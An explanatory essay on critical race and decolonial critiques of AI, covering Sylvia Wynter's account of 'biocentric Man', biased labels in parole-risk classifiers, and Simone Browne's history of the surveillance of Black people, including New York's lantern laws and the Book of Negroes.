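# Critical Race and Decolonial Critiques of AI: Sylvia Wynter's "Biocentric Man" and the Surveillance of Blackness

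## What are critical race and decolonial critiques of AI?

Scholars who make critical race and decolonial critiques of AI argue that AI systems still classify people in ways that began with colonialism and slavery. They work in law, sociology, philosophy, Black studies and, more recently, computer science. Many build on Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican theorist who argues that one Western idea of the human is treated as if it described all humans, or on Simone Browne, a sociologist who traces modern surveillance to the policing of Black people under slavery. Others build on Latin American scholarship about the lasting effects of colonial rule, and some of them describe the mass collection of personal data as a new form of colonialism.

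Parole boards in the United States use statistics to estimate how likely a prisoner is to commit another crime after release. Software can now make these estimates, placing each person in a band such as low or high risk. A researcher with the records can check the software for mistakes by counting how many of the people it marked as high risk did not commit another crime, and seeing whether the share was larger among Black prisoners than among white ones.

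One can also ask why a category such as "likely repeat offender" exists and what it leaves out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Philosophy of Race* (2021) does. Parole statistics treat reoffending as a natural fact or the result of a person's bad choices, although poor social services and prejudiced employers help cause it. A man whom the parole board keeps in prison because of his score loses working years, comes out with worse prospects, and therefore fits the label better than before.

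Counting errors still matters, because a person kept in prison by a mistaken score is harmed, whatever the history of the category. That history also does not show that the category is empty, since some people do reoffend. The critics add that a system could pass every error check and still do harm, if sorting people is itself harmful.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that assigns things to categories, and most modern ones learn from labelled examples. To build one for parole, engineers collect facts about former prisoners (age, past arrests, employment) and label each case with what happened later, usually whether the police arrested that person again within a set number of years. The program starts with arbitrary weights on the facts, uses them to predict each label, compares the predictions with the records, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors.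 After many rounds the weights settle, and the program can turn the facts about a new prisoner into a score. Somebody picks the cut-off above which a score counts as high risk.

People choose the labels before any learning starts, and nothing in the procedure tests whether they chose well. In an invented example, 30 per cent of released prisoners in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime, but the police catch two thirds of those offenders in one neighbourhood and one third in the other. The arrest records will show reoffending rates of 20 per cent and 10 per cent. A classifier that learns the records perfectly will rate people from the more heavily policed neighbourhood as twice as risky, though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

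A benchmark will not catch this if its answers come from the same records. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with an answer key and a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems on equal terms. The score measures agreement with the key. If the key consists of arrests, the top mark goes to whichever system best predicts arrests. (The language models behind chatbots learn at first without such labels, by predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text, but developers then tune them on judgements of good and bad answers, and somebody has to decide what counts as good.)

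Researchers in technical AI ethics measure and reduce harms such as discrimination, often using statistics like the gap in error rates between two groups. They would want to see the parole classifier's mistakes broken down by race. AI safety researchers work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including misuse, misalignment (a system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and loss of human control. They are more likely to study a system that acts on its own for hours at a time and ask whether people could still stop it.

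### Race, colonialism and coloniality

The claim that AI continues an older practice of sorting people depends on treating race as a classification with a history. Most writers in these traditions hold that race is a social kind, not a natural one. Laws, customs and institutions determine which visible features, such as skin colour, mark race and what consequences they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the modern meaning of race, as stable inherited capacities linked to physical traits, to Europe in its age of global empire.

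The classification also changes from place to place. Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from the French colony of Martinique who later joined Algeria's fight for independence, grew up where people drew fine distinctions of shade and class. As a student in Lyon, he faced a much cruder anti-Black racism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frantz Fanon (1925—1961)*. Race is still real despite these differences. In settler states such as the United States and Australia, it helped decide who could claim a homestead or vote, and people who lived under the same rules came to share experiences and interests.

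The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's term "coloniality" connects this history to the present. In *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality*, Quijano (2007) uses "colonialism" for formal political rule by Western European societies over others, which has ended almost everywhere. "Coloniality" is the ranking of peoples, knowledge and labour that colonialism set up and that outlasted colonial rule. Quijano argues that the conquerors of the Americas treated the difference between themselves and the people they conquered as biological. Europeans went on to sort the world's population into "whites", "Indians", "Negroes" and other categories, and used these to assign work, with wages for some and slavery or serfdom for others. They then took the categories for scientific facts that had nothing to do with power. They also regarded Europeans as the subjects who know and everyone else as objects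 of study.

In *On the Coloniality of Being*, the philosopher Nelson Maldonado-Torres states the distinction concisely. He argues that coloniality survives in books, in the criteria for academic performance, in common sense and in how people see themselves. He also adds a necessary qualification to Quijano's version: the Spanish word *raza* did not mean in the sixteenth century what "race" came to mean in nineteenth-century biology. He suggests that the early colonisers persistently suspected that the people they conquered were not fully human, and that scientific racism later expressed this suspicion most explicitly.

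Quijano's argument covers five centuries and the whole world. His main evidence that coloniality persists is that most of the world's exploited people belong to groups that colonisers used to classify the populations they ruled. This pattern fits his account, but it doesn't show how any particular institution maintains the colonial ranking of these groups today. A critic who calls a particular AI system colonial has to show how that system does so.

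Fanon (1952) had already described how such a ranking affects the people within it. His psychological study *Black Skin, White Masks* uses the term "sociogeny" for the social production of what people experience as their nature. He added it to phylogeny, the development of the species, and ontogeny, the development of the individual, because he thought neither could explain the alienation of Black people. In Martinique, for instance, schools taught children to scorn their own Creole, and the better a person's French, the "whiter" that person seemed.

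Epidermalization is Fanon's term for the imposition of race on the body. He wrote that an inferiority complex first has economic causes, and that people then internalise the inferiority, or rather take it into their skin. The Caribbean Philosophical Association's *Frantz Fanon* stresses that colonial society, not nature, gives skin colour its meaning and importance. Fanon based these ideas on clinical and personal observation. His introduction limits his conclusions to the Antilles, but the next chapter extends its argument about language to every colonised man.

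### Three traditions and their quarrels

Critical race theory took shape in American law schools in the 1980s. Crenshaw, Gotanda and colleagues (1995), in *Critical Race Theory*, describe a movement of left-wing scholars, most of them people of colour, who want to understand how white supremacy persisted alongside ideals such as equal protection, and to change the relation between law and racial power. They object above all to the idea that racism consists of separate acts by prejudiced individuals. They argue that this idea would let an employer satisfy the law by dropping its whites-only rule while keeping the same managers and tests of merit. Crenshaw (2011), in *Twenty Years of Critical Race Theory*, places the movement between liberal racial reform and Critical Legal Studies, a school of the 1970s whose members held that apparently neutral legal reasoning protects existing hierarchies.

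Black studies covers a wider subject, examining Black life and thought, and the making of race, through Black intellectual traditions. It became a university field in the United States through student campaigns of the late 1960s, notably the strike at San Francisco State College that began in 1968, but its scholars claim a much longer line of writers, including W. E. B. Du Bois. It also directly influenced critical race theory. Crenshaw and colleagues recall that many of them had spent their college years in Afro-American studies departments and student activism, and then found that participants in law school debates assumed away the problem they had been studying.

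Decolonial theory came largely from Latin American writers, including Quijano and the Argentines Enrique Dussel and Walter Mignolo. They begin with the conquest of the Americas and ask how coloniality works and how to end it. The traditions overlap. Maldonado-Torres, for example, uses both Fanon and Wynter, whom Black studies scholars also claim as their own.

Critical race and decolonial critiques still disagree, for example about law. Crenshaw and colleagues criticise civil rights doctrine severely, but they call the ban on explicit exclusion a progressive moment and say civil rights victories made their own careers possible. In Quijano's account, better anti-discrimination law in one rich country leaves most of a worldwide ranking of labour and knowledge in place.

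Critics disagree more sharply about whether anti-Blackness, a pattern of treating Black people as less than fully human that organises society, is one case of a general colonial ranking or something distinct. Frank Wilderson, the best-known writer in the current of Black studies called Afropessimism, argues that it is distinct. According to *Stethoscope to the World*, an article on Afropessimism and Marxism, Wilderson came to treat anti-Blackness as more basic than white supremacy. On this account, violence against other minorities depends on circumstances and ideology, whereas violence against Black people needs no occasion because the very idea of the human rests on it. Thomas (2018), in *Afro-Blue Notes*, replies that this is an American view of slavery that leaves out Africa, most of the diaspora and the long record of Black revolt. If Wilderson is right, a remedy designed for "marginalised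 groups" in general will miss what is specific to Black people, but if Thomas is right, critics should be slow to treat one country's history as the condition of Black people everywhere.

Scholars also disagree about whether capitalism or culture does more to sustain racism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that employers gain when racial divisions hold wages down, but that the search for profit can also disrupt racist customs. The cultural theorist Stuart Hall thought the two work together and that neither is a sufficient cause.

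### How the critique reached AI

Safiya Noble, an information scholar, applied this kind of thinking to Google's search engine in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). Noble entered phrases about identity and recorded the results. A search for "black girls" returned pornography near the top of the list. *AI and Blackness* (Dancy and Saucier, 2021) takes from the book the point that search results are not neutral, because they reproduce a society's existing beliefs in the service of advertising. Google later changed the results for that phrase, which shows that the company could repair a bad result once somebody had publicised it, but not that it had repaired the cause.

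A year later, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin named this pattern the "New Jim Code" in *Race After Technology* (2019). The term refers to new technologies that reproduce existing inequities, though people promote and see them as more objective or progressive than the discrimination of an earlier era. It plays on Jim Crow, the system of segregation laws in the American South. Benjamin's argument is much like the one critical race theorists had made about merit. A prisoner's lawyer can challenge a parole officer who shows prejudice, but a computer-generated score is harder to challenge because it looks like a factual finding.

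In *The Whiteness of AI*, which Victoria Heath summarises in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal argue that people in the English-speaking West mostly imagine intelligent machines as white. They attribute this partly to a culture that ascribes intelligence primarily to white people.

Wynter's "Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom" (2003) examines how Europeans since the Renaissance have defined the human, and whom they left out. The essay is not about AI. Later authors who rely on it made the connection to AI, and whether that connection holds depends on their arguments.

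In 2021, Dancy and Saucier argued that AI ethics has dwelt too long on bias and representation, and should examine the idea of the human behind the design of intelligent systems. As an illustration, they looked up how closely ConceptNet, an open-source network of word meanings, related racial terms to words for the human and the less than human. ConceptNet's makers had already applied a procedure to reduce bias, but "white woman" was still much more closely related to "woman" than "black man" was to "man", and "black man" was more related to the less-than-human words.

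The audit relies on sparse data. ConceptNet held 41 links for "white man", nine for "white woman", six for "black man" and none for "black woman", against more than a thousand each for "man" and "woman". When a term has no entry, the system estimates a value by cutting letters off the end until the remainder matches the start of known terms, then averaging the values of those terms. The scores for "black woman", which were low for both human and less-than-human words, may therefore reflect spelling as much as meaning. Dancy and Saucier present the audit as an initial exploration. It supports their claim that something remained after the de-biasing, but it can't show that Wynter's account of the human explains the remainder better than a shortage of data does. The uneven number of links does, however, reflect whom the sources describe.

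In *Identifying Potential Inlets of Man in the Artificial Intelligence Development Process*, Workman and Dancy (2024) turned from a finished system to how developers build one. They looked for the points in that process where Wynter's "biocentric Man" enters. This is her name for the Western idea of the human as a purely biological being.

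## What does Sylvia Wynter mean by "biocentric Man"?

"Biocentric Man" is Wynter's term for a picture of humans as purely biological beings. People who hold this picture also believe that evolution has equipped some people better than others, and that success proves who they are. Wynter argues that the Western middle class based the picture on itself and then mistook it for a description of the species. She thinks most educated people now live by it without having chosen it, and it places Black people and the poor at the bottom of humanity.

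In *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom*, Wynter (2003) traces the portrait of Man across eighty pages, from the medieval Church to the American prison. The essay is hard to read because it has sentences that run to half a page and draws on dozens of other scholars, but its argument has a clear order and needs only a few special terms.

### The terms

Wynter takes the term "descriptive statement" from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. *Sylvia Wynter* (McKittrick, 2015) opens a long conversation with her by quoting a passage in which Bateson describes an engine whose governor varies the fuel supply to keep the flywheel turning at a constant speed. Bodies regulate their temperature in a similar way. Bateson thought that minds and societies also change many things to keep one description of themselves true. Wynter uses the term for the description that a society protects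 most carefully, its working answer to the question of what a human is. On her account, teachers, priests and scientists may disagree about a great deal, but their disagreements normally don't change that answer.

Each answer produces a genre of the human, a particular way of being human with its own standards for a good man or woman. In the seventeenth century a Spanish missionary, Antonio de Teruel, reported that people in the kingdom of the Congo found the darkest skin the most beautiful. Mothers rubbed their babies with an ointment and laid them in the sun to darken them. Children who had never seen a white person ran away in terror, just as Spanish children ran from Black people. Wynter quotes the report to show that both peoples took their own bodies as the norm. The one difference she sees is that Christian Europeans believed their God and their standards held for everybody.

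Wynter uses "overrepresentation" to mean treating one genre as if it were the whole species, not having too many members of a group in a sample. Her clearest example is climate change. In 2007 *Time* reported a United Nations panel's finding that human activities cause global warming. Talking to McKittrick, Wynter objected that the Masai, East African herders, had nothing to do with it. She blamed the way of life of the Western middle classes and of everyone who had copied them. Climate scientists say "human" mainly to rule out natural causes such as volcanoes, so the phrase "human activities" isn't false. The problem arises when people discuss remedies and ask what "we" must give up, as if herders and frequent flyers had done equal damage.

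Man is the genre that Western people have overrepresented in this way. Its two versions, which Wynter calls Man1 and Man2, both grew out of an older Christian definition.

### From the sinner to the breadwinner

The table sets out the three definitions as Wynter describes them.

| | The Christian | Man1 | Man2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Medieval Western Europe | Renaissance to the eighteenth century | Late eighteenth century to the present |
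| What a human is | A fallen creature in need of redemption | A rational subject of the state | An organism competing for scarce resources |
| Source of rank | God | Nature, acting for God | Evolution |
| The great danger | Sin | Unreason | Scarcity |
| Ideal figure | The celibate priest | The rational ruler or settler | The breadwinner or investor |
| The "Other" | Heretics, infidels, Jews, lepers | Indigenous Americans, enslaved Africans, the mad | Black people, colonised "natives", the poor and jobless |

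The medieval Church taught that everyone inherits Adam's sin. Celibate priests stood for the redeemed spirit and ordinary people for the fallen flesh, so the clergy outranked the laity, including kings. Astronomy and geography seemed to support this ranking. Scholars held that the earth lay motionless at the centre of the universe, its lowest place, beneath the perfect heavens. They also held that only the region around Jerusalem was habitable, because God's grace kept it above the water. People could not feel the earth move, and could take this as evidence for the doctrine. Wynter calls such knowledge adaptive because it helps a social order keep going, whether or not it is accurate.

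Lay scholars of the Renaissance wanted to escape this scheme, in which their sinfulness barred them from reliable knowledge. The Italian philosopher Pico della Mirandola rewrote the story of Adam without the Fall. In his version, God places Adam at the midpoint of creation, free to sink to the level of the beasts or to rise by using his reason. Under this new definition, the human, or Man1, is a rational being who masters his passions and obeys the laws of the state.

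Wynter thinks the change did enormous good. If God had made the world for humanity's sake, he must have made it by rules that humans could discover. Following the scholar Fernand Hallyn, she argues that this belief allowed Copernicus to propose that the earth moves and opened the way to modern physics. She also thinks the change gave Europeans a new way to rank people, and she shows this best in her account of a legal problem the Spanish crown faced.

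Papal decrees from 1455 onwards allowed Christian kings to take the lands of non-Christians and to enslave "enemies of Christ", meaning people who had refused the Gospel. But no apostle had reached the Americas, so the people there could not have refused it. The crown's jurists therefore wrote the *Requerimiento*, a declaration for expeditions to read out before they attacked. It offered listeners a choice between accepting the king and Christ and losing their land and freedom. The Cenú people replied that the pope must have been drunk when he gave away what was not his, and that the king who asked for it must have been mad.

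King Ferdinand's advisers eventually found a better argument in the work of the Scottish theologian John Mair, who had taken from Aristotle the idea that some people are slaves by nature. Spain's title now depended on the conquered people's nature instead of their actions.

At Valladolid in 1550, the royal historian Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda defended this position against Bartolomé de Las Casas, a missionary priest. Sepúlveda held that the Indigenous peoples were to Spaniards "almost as monkeys are to men", and treated Aztec human sacrifice as proof that the Aztecs lacked natural reason. Las Casas answered that the Aztecs killed innocent people for the good of the commonwealth, to honour gods they believed in, and so were reasoning from a mistaken premise. Wynter finds two definitions of the human in this dispute. A Christian could grant that other peoples had gods, if false ones, but someone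 who defined the human by reason, and equated reason with European reason, could see other ways of life only as lacking reason.

Wynter's claim that race replaced God rests on a general view of societies that she takes from the anthropologist Maurice Godelier. In this view, people make their own social order but hide this from themselves by crediting it to gods or ancestors, which leaves those at the bottom with nobody to blame. Once Europeans had stopped deriving rank from God's will, they needed another source for it outside human control, and they chose nature. They used race to identify the rank that nature had supposedly given each person. Quijano describes race as a colonial invention, and Wynter adds that it took over religion's role in justifying the social order.

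Europeans ranked Africans as the lowest humans, next to the apes. Las Casas himself had proposed bringing African slaves to spare the Indigenous people, believing that traders had acquired the slaves lawfully, and he bitterly repented when he learned otherwise. By the late 1530s Spain had declared the Indigenous people legally free, which left Africans as the only people the colonists enslaved outright. Christian tradition had also long linked black skin with sin.

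Man2 appeared when owners of capital challenged the landed gentry, who justified their rank by God's design. In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus argued that population grows geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8) while food grows only arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4), so the state should leave the poor to the consequences. Darwin then explained the origin of species without a designer. Wynter thinks the two ideas together produced a view of the human as an organism struggling against scarcity, and of the ideal human as one who wins that struggle by holding a job or, better still, accumulating capital.

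Wynter calls the winners in this view "selected" by evolution and the losers "dysselected". Nobody can know in advance which group they belong to, so people infer it from success and failure, which makes the reasoning circular. In 1933 the Black American educator Carter G. Woodson observed that schools taught white pupils that their ancestors had done everything worth doing, and Black pupils that theirs had done nothing. Black pupils lost heart and did worse, and people then took their results as evidence of lower ability. Wynter thinks this was useful to white workers, who had failed by the standard of class but could still count themselves selected by race as long as Black Americans stayed below them.

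### "No Humans Involved"

Wynter (1994) had already applied these ideas to a specific case in *No Humans Involved*, an open letter to her colleagues. She wrote it in May 1992, a few weeks after a jury in suburban Simi Valley acquitted the police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist, and unrest broke out in Los Angeles. A radio report had said that the city's judicial officials routinely used the initials N.H.I., for "no humans involved", for cases involving violations of the rights of young, jobless Black men from the inner city.

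Wynter asks how anyone could come to see these men that way. She borrows the sociologist Helen Fein's term "universe of obligation", meaning the circle of people who owe one another protection. In Fein's study of the Armenian genocide and the Holocaust, the killers' society had placed the victims outside that circle long before the killing. Wynter thinks that in the United States Man2 determines who is inside the circle, based on work as well as colour. After the civil rights movement a Black middle class moved inside, though not on equal terms. The jobless young men left behind were stigmatised both as Black and as poor. She cites a *New York Times* editorial from that month which reported that Black men made up 6 per cent of the population and 47 per cent of prisoners.

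Wynter was most troubled that the officials were educated people. She tells her fellow academics that "we ourselves" would have taught them. Woodson had written that there would be "no lynching if it did not start in the classroom", and Wynter extends the charge to economics, history and the other disciplines that treat the existing ranking of people as the result of natural differences.

Wynter's evidence for the label itself is thin. She cites only the radio report, and she does not show that any official learned contempt from a social science course. The prison figures show a huge disproportion but do not explain it. Ordinary callousness towards people who can't make trouble would also produce such a label, and officials would then apply it to powerless victims of any colour. Counting the cases that officials filed under N.H.I. could help separate the two explanations. The theory does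 account for the combination of race and joblessness, which someone looking for simple prejudice against all Black people would miss.

### An animal that tells stories

Wynter uses "biocentric" for the view that humans are purely biological beings. (The term is unrelated to biocentrism in environmental ethics, which gives moral weight to all living things.) She objects to the word "purely". She admires the biological sciences and calls their achievements dazzling, including the cracking of the genetic code. But she says humans are organisms that live by stories about what they are, and that nobody can explain their behaviour without those stories.

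Wynter worked this out through Fanon's idea of sociogeny. Her 2001 essay "Towards the Sociogenic Principle" is her most detailed study of Fanon, according to The Brotherwise Dispatch (2016), and treats being Black as a matter of consciousness. Its subtitle ends with "what it is like to be Black", echoing the philosopher Thomas Nagel's question about what it is like to be a bat. Nagel's bat has its kind of experience because of the body it was born with, but Wynter argues that the experience of being Black also depends on the meaning a society gives to the body.

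The sociogenic principle is the code by which a society fixes such meanings. In the conversation with McKittrick, Wynter describes humans as following two sets of instructions, one carried by genes, as in every species, and one carried by origin stories. People learn from these stories who counts as a good example of their kind and who as a failure. She thinks the stories work through the body, because living up to the code sets off the brain's chemical rewards and falling short blocks them. People then behave in ways that maintain the social order, and that order makes the stories look true.

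Wynter uses two examples to show that the stories people share about where they come from can override the body's interest in staying alive. Bees in a hive cooperate because of their genes, while humans cooperate with millions of strangers because they share such a story, and soldiers will die for it. Her other example, closer to Fanon, is skin bleaching, which genes do not explain. In 2007 Jamaica's health minister banned unlicensed vendors from selling skin-whitening creams, some of which were damaging people's faces.

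Wynter tells McKittrick, "If the biocentrists are right, then everything I'm saying is wrong." Few biologists believe that genes alone direct human conduct, so her argument is at less risk than the quotation suggests. She also makes a bolder claim, that the brain's reward system responds to each culture's code for being human. Researchers could test this by comparing people from different cultures, but in her 2003 essay she cites no such comparison and relies on a 1980 article by the biologist James Danielli.

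### Is the history a cause?

Wynter's account runs from medieval monks to American prisons and explains a great deal if it is right. She uses strong words for it, such as "lawlike" and "indispensable", but her own dates limit what it can explain. The Portuguese reached Senegal in 1444 and were enslaving Africans as enemies of Christ before Pico was born in 1463, so Man1 can't have started the Atlantic slave trade. It could have helped to justify and extend the trade once the religious argument had failed, as the Spanish case suggests. Wynter partly concedes this, since she also says that Europeans could invent Man only because they had colonised others. The influence then runs in both directions, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against her.

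A simpler reading of the Spanish case is that greed came first and the definition of the human followed. Ferdinand wanted land and labour, and his jurists gave him the justification he asked for. Wynter, however, calls capitalism an indispensable but only "proximate" function of Man, and in a note she disagrees with a fellow scholar, Kelvin Santiago-Valles, who treats political and commercial forces as the drivers. She has a reason, since what people want depends partly on who they think they are, and a monk and a merchant will pursue different ends. This shows that definitions matter, but not that they matter most. Showing that would require comparing societies that faced similar economic pressures with different ideas of the human, which Wynter doesn't do.

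Much of the essay relies on analogy instead. The colour line "reoccupies" the place of the line between heaven and earth, and the jobless take the place of the leper. These analogies can be illuminating, but a resemblance between an arrangement in 1300 and one in 1900 does not show that the first produced the second. Wynter is far more convincing where she traces how an argument was passed on, as from Aristotle to Mair to Ferdinand's councils to Sepúlveda.

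### A group, an ideal or a rule?

Wynter uses "Man" for several things. Sometimes it means a group, "the Western and westernized (or conversely) global middle classes". More often it means an ideal, the rational ruler or the successful breadwinner. It also works as a rule for ranking people by how far they are from that ideal.

The most coherent reading of Wynter is that Man is an ideal which people use as a rule for judging one another, and that the global middle classes are those who score best by it. This reading explains why poor whites feel like failures and how some Black families moved inside the circle of obligation, which Wynter could not explain if Man were simply white people. By this rule, white workers have the right colour but the wrong income, and the Black middle class has the reverse, so each gets partial credit. Wynter blurs the distinction between the ideal and the people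 who benefit from it when she writes of Man's "well-being", because an ideal has no well-being, and those people may not all believe in it.

The evidence a critic needs depends on whether "Man" means a group, an ideal or a rule. Figures on income or imprisonment show how a group fares. To find an ideal, a critic has to read textbooks, laws and advertisements. Finding a rule requires looking at decisions to see whether people are treated differently when they differ only in their distance from the ideal. Wynter has plenty of evidence from texts, some from figures, and very little from decisions.

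### Is she fair to science?

Darwin's theory does not support the conclusions that Man2's admirers draw from it. Natural selection means that organisms with certain inherited traits leave more offspring in a given environment. A trait that helps in one place may harm in another. Reproduction is the theory's only measure of success, so wealth without children does not count. Geneticists also find far more variation within human populations than between them, which is hard to reconcile with a natural ranking of races.

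Wynter would accept most of this. She objects that Darwin's account of human origins is part science and part myth. In support, she quotes Glynn Isaac, a researcher on human evolution, who remarked that people read any account of human origins as a replacement for Genesis and look to it for values. That fairly describes eugenics and books such as *The Bell Curve*, which she cites. But she also places the contradiction between science and myth at the core of the theory itself. Isaac's remark is about how people use theories of origins, and it doesn't show that Darwin's was wrong about humans.

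Wynter also overstates how far modern scholars assume that humans are purely biological. She herself draws on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who argues that language and the brain evolved together, and the paleontologist Juan Luis Arsuaga, who calls humans a storytelling species. Both scientists already study the kind of animal she describes. Her criticism fits economics better, at least where economists treat self-interested accumulation as human nature.

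Wynter is surprisingly generous to European science for a critic of European claims to universality. She holds that every earlier astronomy, including those of Egypt and China, stayed tied to its society's ranking of people, however well it predicted the heavens, and that only the West separated astronomy from such rankings. Such a sweeping claim would need a close study of those other traditions, and she discusses mainly the Greek one.

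If scholars of society normally produce whatever knowledge their order needs, it isn't obvious how Wynter herself can see past that order. She answers with an idea from the Eritrean anthropologist Asmarom Legesse. Every order has a "liminal" category of people whose exclusion marks its boundary, and when those people leave their assigned place, others can see that somebody drew the boundary. Lay scholars once did this to the Church. Wynter thought that the young men of Los Angeles had just done it to the United States, and that Black studies should supply the matching ideas. Her answer explains how excluded people could make new insights possible, but it gives no way to tell a true insight from a mistaken one.

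### A new humanism, or none

Wynter wants to keep the idea of the human but define it so that nobody has to fall short of it. She builds on the Martinican poet Aimé Césaire, who called in 1946 for a science that would begin from the study of words. She imagines researchers working out how stories shape brains and societies, so that people could choose their stories knowingly. In *The Re-Enchantment of Humanism*, Guharoy and Sorger summarise an interview she gave to the anthropologist David Scott and describe her proposal as a new humanism. McKittrick prefers the term "counterhumanism".

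As McKittrick presents it, Denise Ferreira da Silva's reading sets Wynter beside the French philosopher Michel Foucault and stresses the violence of conquest and colonisation, which is missing from his history of modern knowledge. This supports Wynter's diagnosis but makes her remedy, a better description of the human, look less sufficient. If conquest helped to build the modern world, a better description would not by itself return the land and the money. Wynter can reply that the old description helped to make the seizure look just, and that people who still believe it will see no reason to give anything back.

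Not all of Wynter's defenders want land returned along the old lines. Nandita Sharma, another contributor to McKittrick's volume, uses Wynter to argue against dividing the people harmed by colonialism into natives and non-natives. Her approach protects migrants from being called colonisers, but a people with a claim to a particular valley may find such a broad "we" unhelpful.

Afropessimists have a more basic objection to any humanism. If Frank Wilderson is right that the idea of the human rests on violence against Black people, then a new humanism will need the same victims as the old one. Wynter agrees that Man rests on this violence, but she doesn't think every idea of the human must. She supports this with examples of societies that had other foundations. Medieval Christians organised their world around sin, with Jews, heretics and lepers as its outcasts, and the Congolese whom Teruel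 met took Blackness as their standard of beauty. Anti-Blackness therefore became the foundation of a social order at some point in history, and it can stop being one.

Yet one part of her theory supports Wilderson. In the 1992 letter, Wynter says that each human order depends on excluding a liminal category. If that holds for every order, her new humanism will have outcasts too, and she would have to explain why they would not once again be Black. She answers that people have excluded others without knowing the rule they were following, and could stop once they understood it. This is only a hope, because people often understand whom they are excluding.

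The two camps share much in practice. In *Black Studies In the Wake*, Sharpe (2015) draws on Wynter in the same passage where she takes up Saidiya Hartman's idea of slavery's "afterlife", the shortened lives, poverty and imprisonment that still follow from slavery. A scholar can accept that slavery's ranking of lives persists without deciding whether the concept of the human is beyond repair.

McKittrick defends Wynter most directly. She writes that Wynter treats "human" as a verb, something people do together, so that no one is more fully human than anyone else, and that Wynter does not aim to replace Man with another ideal figure, which would only create new failures. Treating "human" as a verb answers the worry about new outcasts better than a revised definition would, but it leaves open how a court or school, which has to apply some standard to people, could apply this one.

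## What does Simone Browne mean by the surveillance of Blackness?

Simone Browne uses "the surveillance of Blackness" to mean how governments, slaveholders and ordinary white people have watched, marked and recorded Black people. She argues that this surveillance also helped define what it meant to be Black. Wynter drew her evidence mostly from theology, philosophy and science, while Browne focuses more on what owners and officials did in *Dark Matters* (2015), from branding captives in the slave trade to searching women's hair at airports.

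The book partly criticises surveillance studies, the field that examines how organisations track and sort people. Scholars in the field often start from the Panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham planned in 1786. Its inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching, so they would learn to watch themselves. Foucault used it as a model of modern power, which works through self-discipline more than public violence. Browne compares the Panopticon with a 1789 plan of the slave ship *Brooks* and asks what kinds of people the two spaces would produce. According to Greene's *Digital Dark Matters*, she also found that Bentham had sailed on a ship carrying enslaved young women during the journey on which he sketched the prison. This makes the field's silence about slavery look odd, though it doesn't show that the slave trade shaped the Panopticon.

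"Racializing surveillance", the central term of Browne's book, means watching and recording people in ways that create or enforce racial boundaries. In *Introduction, and Other Dark Matters*, Browne adds that discriminatory treatment often follows. In an example she takes from the media scholar John Fiske, observers ignore white men who stand on a street talking or hand each other something, but treat Black men who do the same as suspects. A camera that films both groups becomes racializing when the people behind it act on one group's behaviour and ignore the other's, because everyone on the street then learns who is supposed to be there.

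### A candle after dark

In 1712 a group of enslaved people in New York set fire to a shed, attacked the people who came running, and killed nine of them. According to a letter from the governor, Robert Hunter, the court condemned 27 people and the authorities executed 21. *Letters of 1712 Slave Revolt* (CUNY Academic Commons, 2021) reprints the letter with a law that the city's Common Council passed the following March. The law barred enslaved Black and Indigenous people over fourteen from the streets of the lower city more than an hour after sunset, unless they carried a lantern with a lit candle that others could plainly see. The penalty was 39 lashes at the public whipping post, if the owner wanted it.

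The council passed a fuller version in 1731, which also named "Mulatto" slaves. *A Law For Regulating Negroes and Slaves in the Night Time*, reproduced by Learning for Justice, allowed any of the king's subjects in the city to seize an enslaved person who had no light and take them to the mayor, the recorder or an alderman, or to the watch-house if it was late. The official could jail them until the owner paid the captor four shillings and the costs. The owner could again request a whipping, now of up to forty lashes. People walking with their owner, or with a white member or servant of the household, needed no lantern, and up to three people working for their owner could share one.

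This surveillance required no written records. The law made enslaved people carry a light that exposed them to view, and it paid others to catch those without one. It also protected owners' interests, since only the owner could request the whipping. The law applied only to enslaved people, though later summaries, including Greene's, often extend it to all Black New Yorkers. Free Black people could legally walk without a candle, but someone seeking the four-shilling reward could hardly have told in the dark who was free and who was enslaved.

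Browne's term "black luminosity" comes from this case. It means forcing light onto Black people so that others can see them and check whether they are where they are allowed to be. In a passage that the Hampton Institute quotes, she calls it "a form of boundary maintenance occurring at the site of the black body", and extends it from candles to torches and the flashbulbs used to photograph lynchings. In her interview with Garcia-Rojas, *The Surveillance of Blackness*, she welcomes graduate student Josh Scannell's comparison with Omnipresence, a New York police programme that lights certain housing projects through the night. The comparison holds for light as a tool of policing, but a critic would have to show how the police chose the places, because Omnipresence doesn't specify a race as the lantern law did.

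### Runaways and the Book of Negroes

Owners used newspapers to find enslaved people who had run away. *Thompson Notes Combined* (2019), from the Northeast Slavery Records Index, transcribes a notice that Johanna Kelsall of New York placed in August 1734 for a man known as Johnsey. She described him as about 25, short and bandy-legged, with a "yellow" complexion and fairly long hair, and offered forty shillings, ten times the fee for catching somebody without a lantern. A notice like this turned any reader into a possible captor. Kelsall's notice also recorded that he could write, and that he wrote his name as Jonathan Stow. Browne reads such notices both as instruments for recapturing people and as evidence that people escaped.

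The largest record in the book comes from the end of the American Revolution. Britain had promised freedom to people who escaped from rebel owners and joined its side, but in the peace treaty it agreed not to carry away "any Negroes, or other Property". George Washington wanted the people back. The British commander, Sir Guy Carleton, meant to keep the promise and negotiated a compromise in which officials would list everyone who left, so that Britain could compensate the owners later. DocsTeach's *Inspection Roll of Negroes Book No. 2* notes that nobody has found a record of any payment.

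The result was the Book of Negroes, a ledger of 3,000 people who sailed from New York between 23 April and 30 November 1783. British and American officials each kept a version, according to Nova Scotia Archives' *Book of Negroes*. They recorded each person's name, age and appearance, anyone who claimed to own them, and how they had left slavery. The National Archives' *'The Book of Negroes'* reproduces the entry for Jemima Bull, 26, described as a "Slender Wench", who had left her owner in Rhode Island in 1779 and gone with the British troops. Her entry ends with "G.B.C.", for General Birch's Certificate, a pass from a British officer that certified its holder's freedom.

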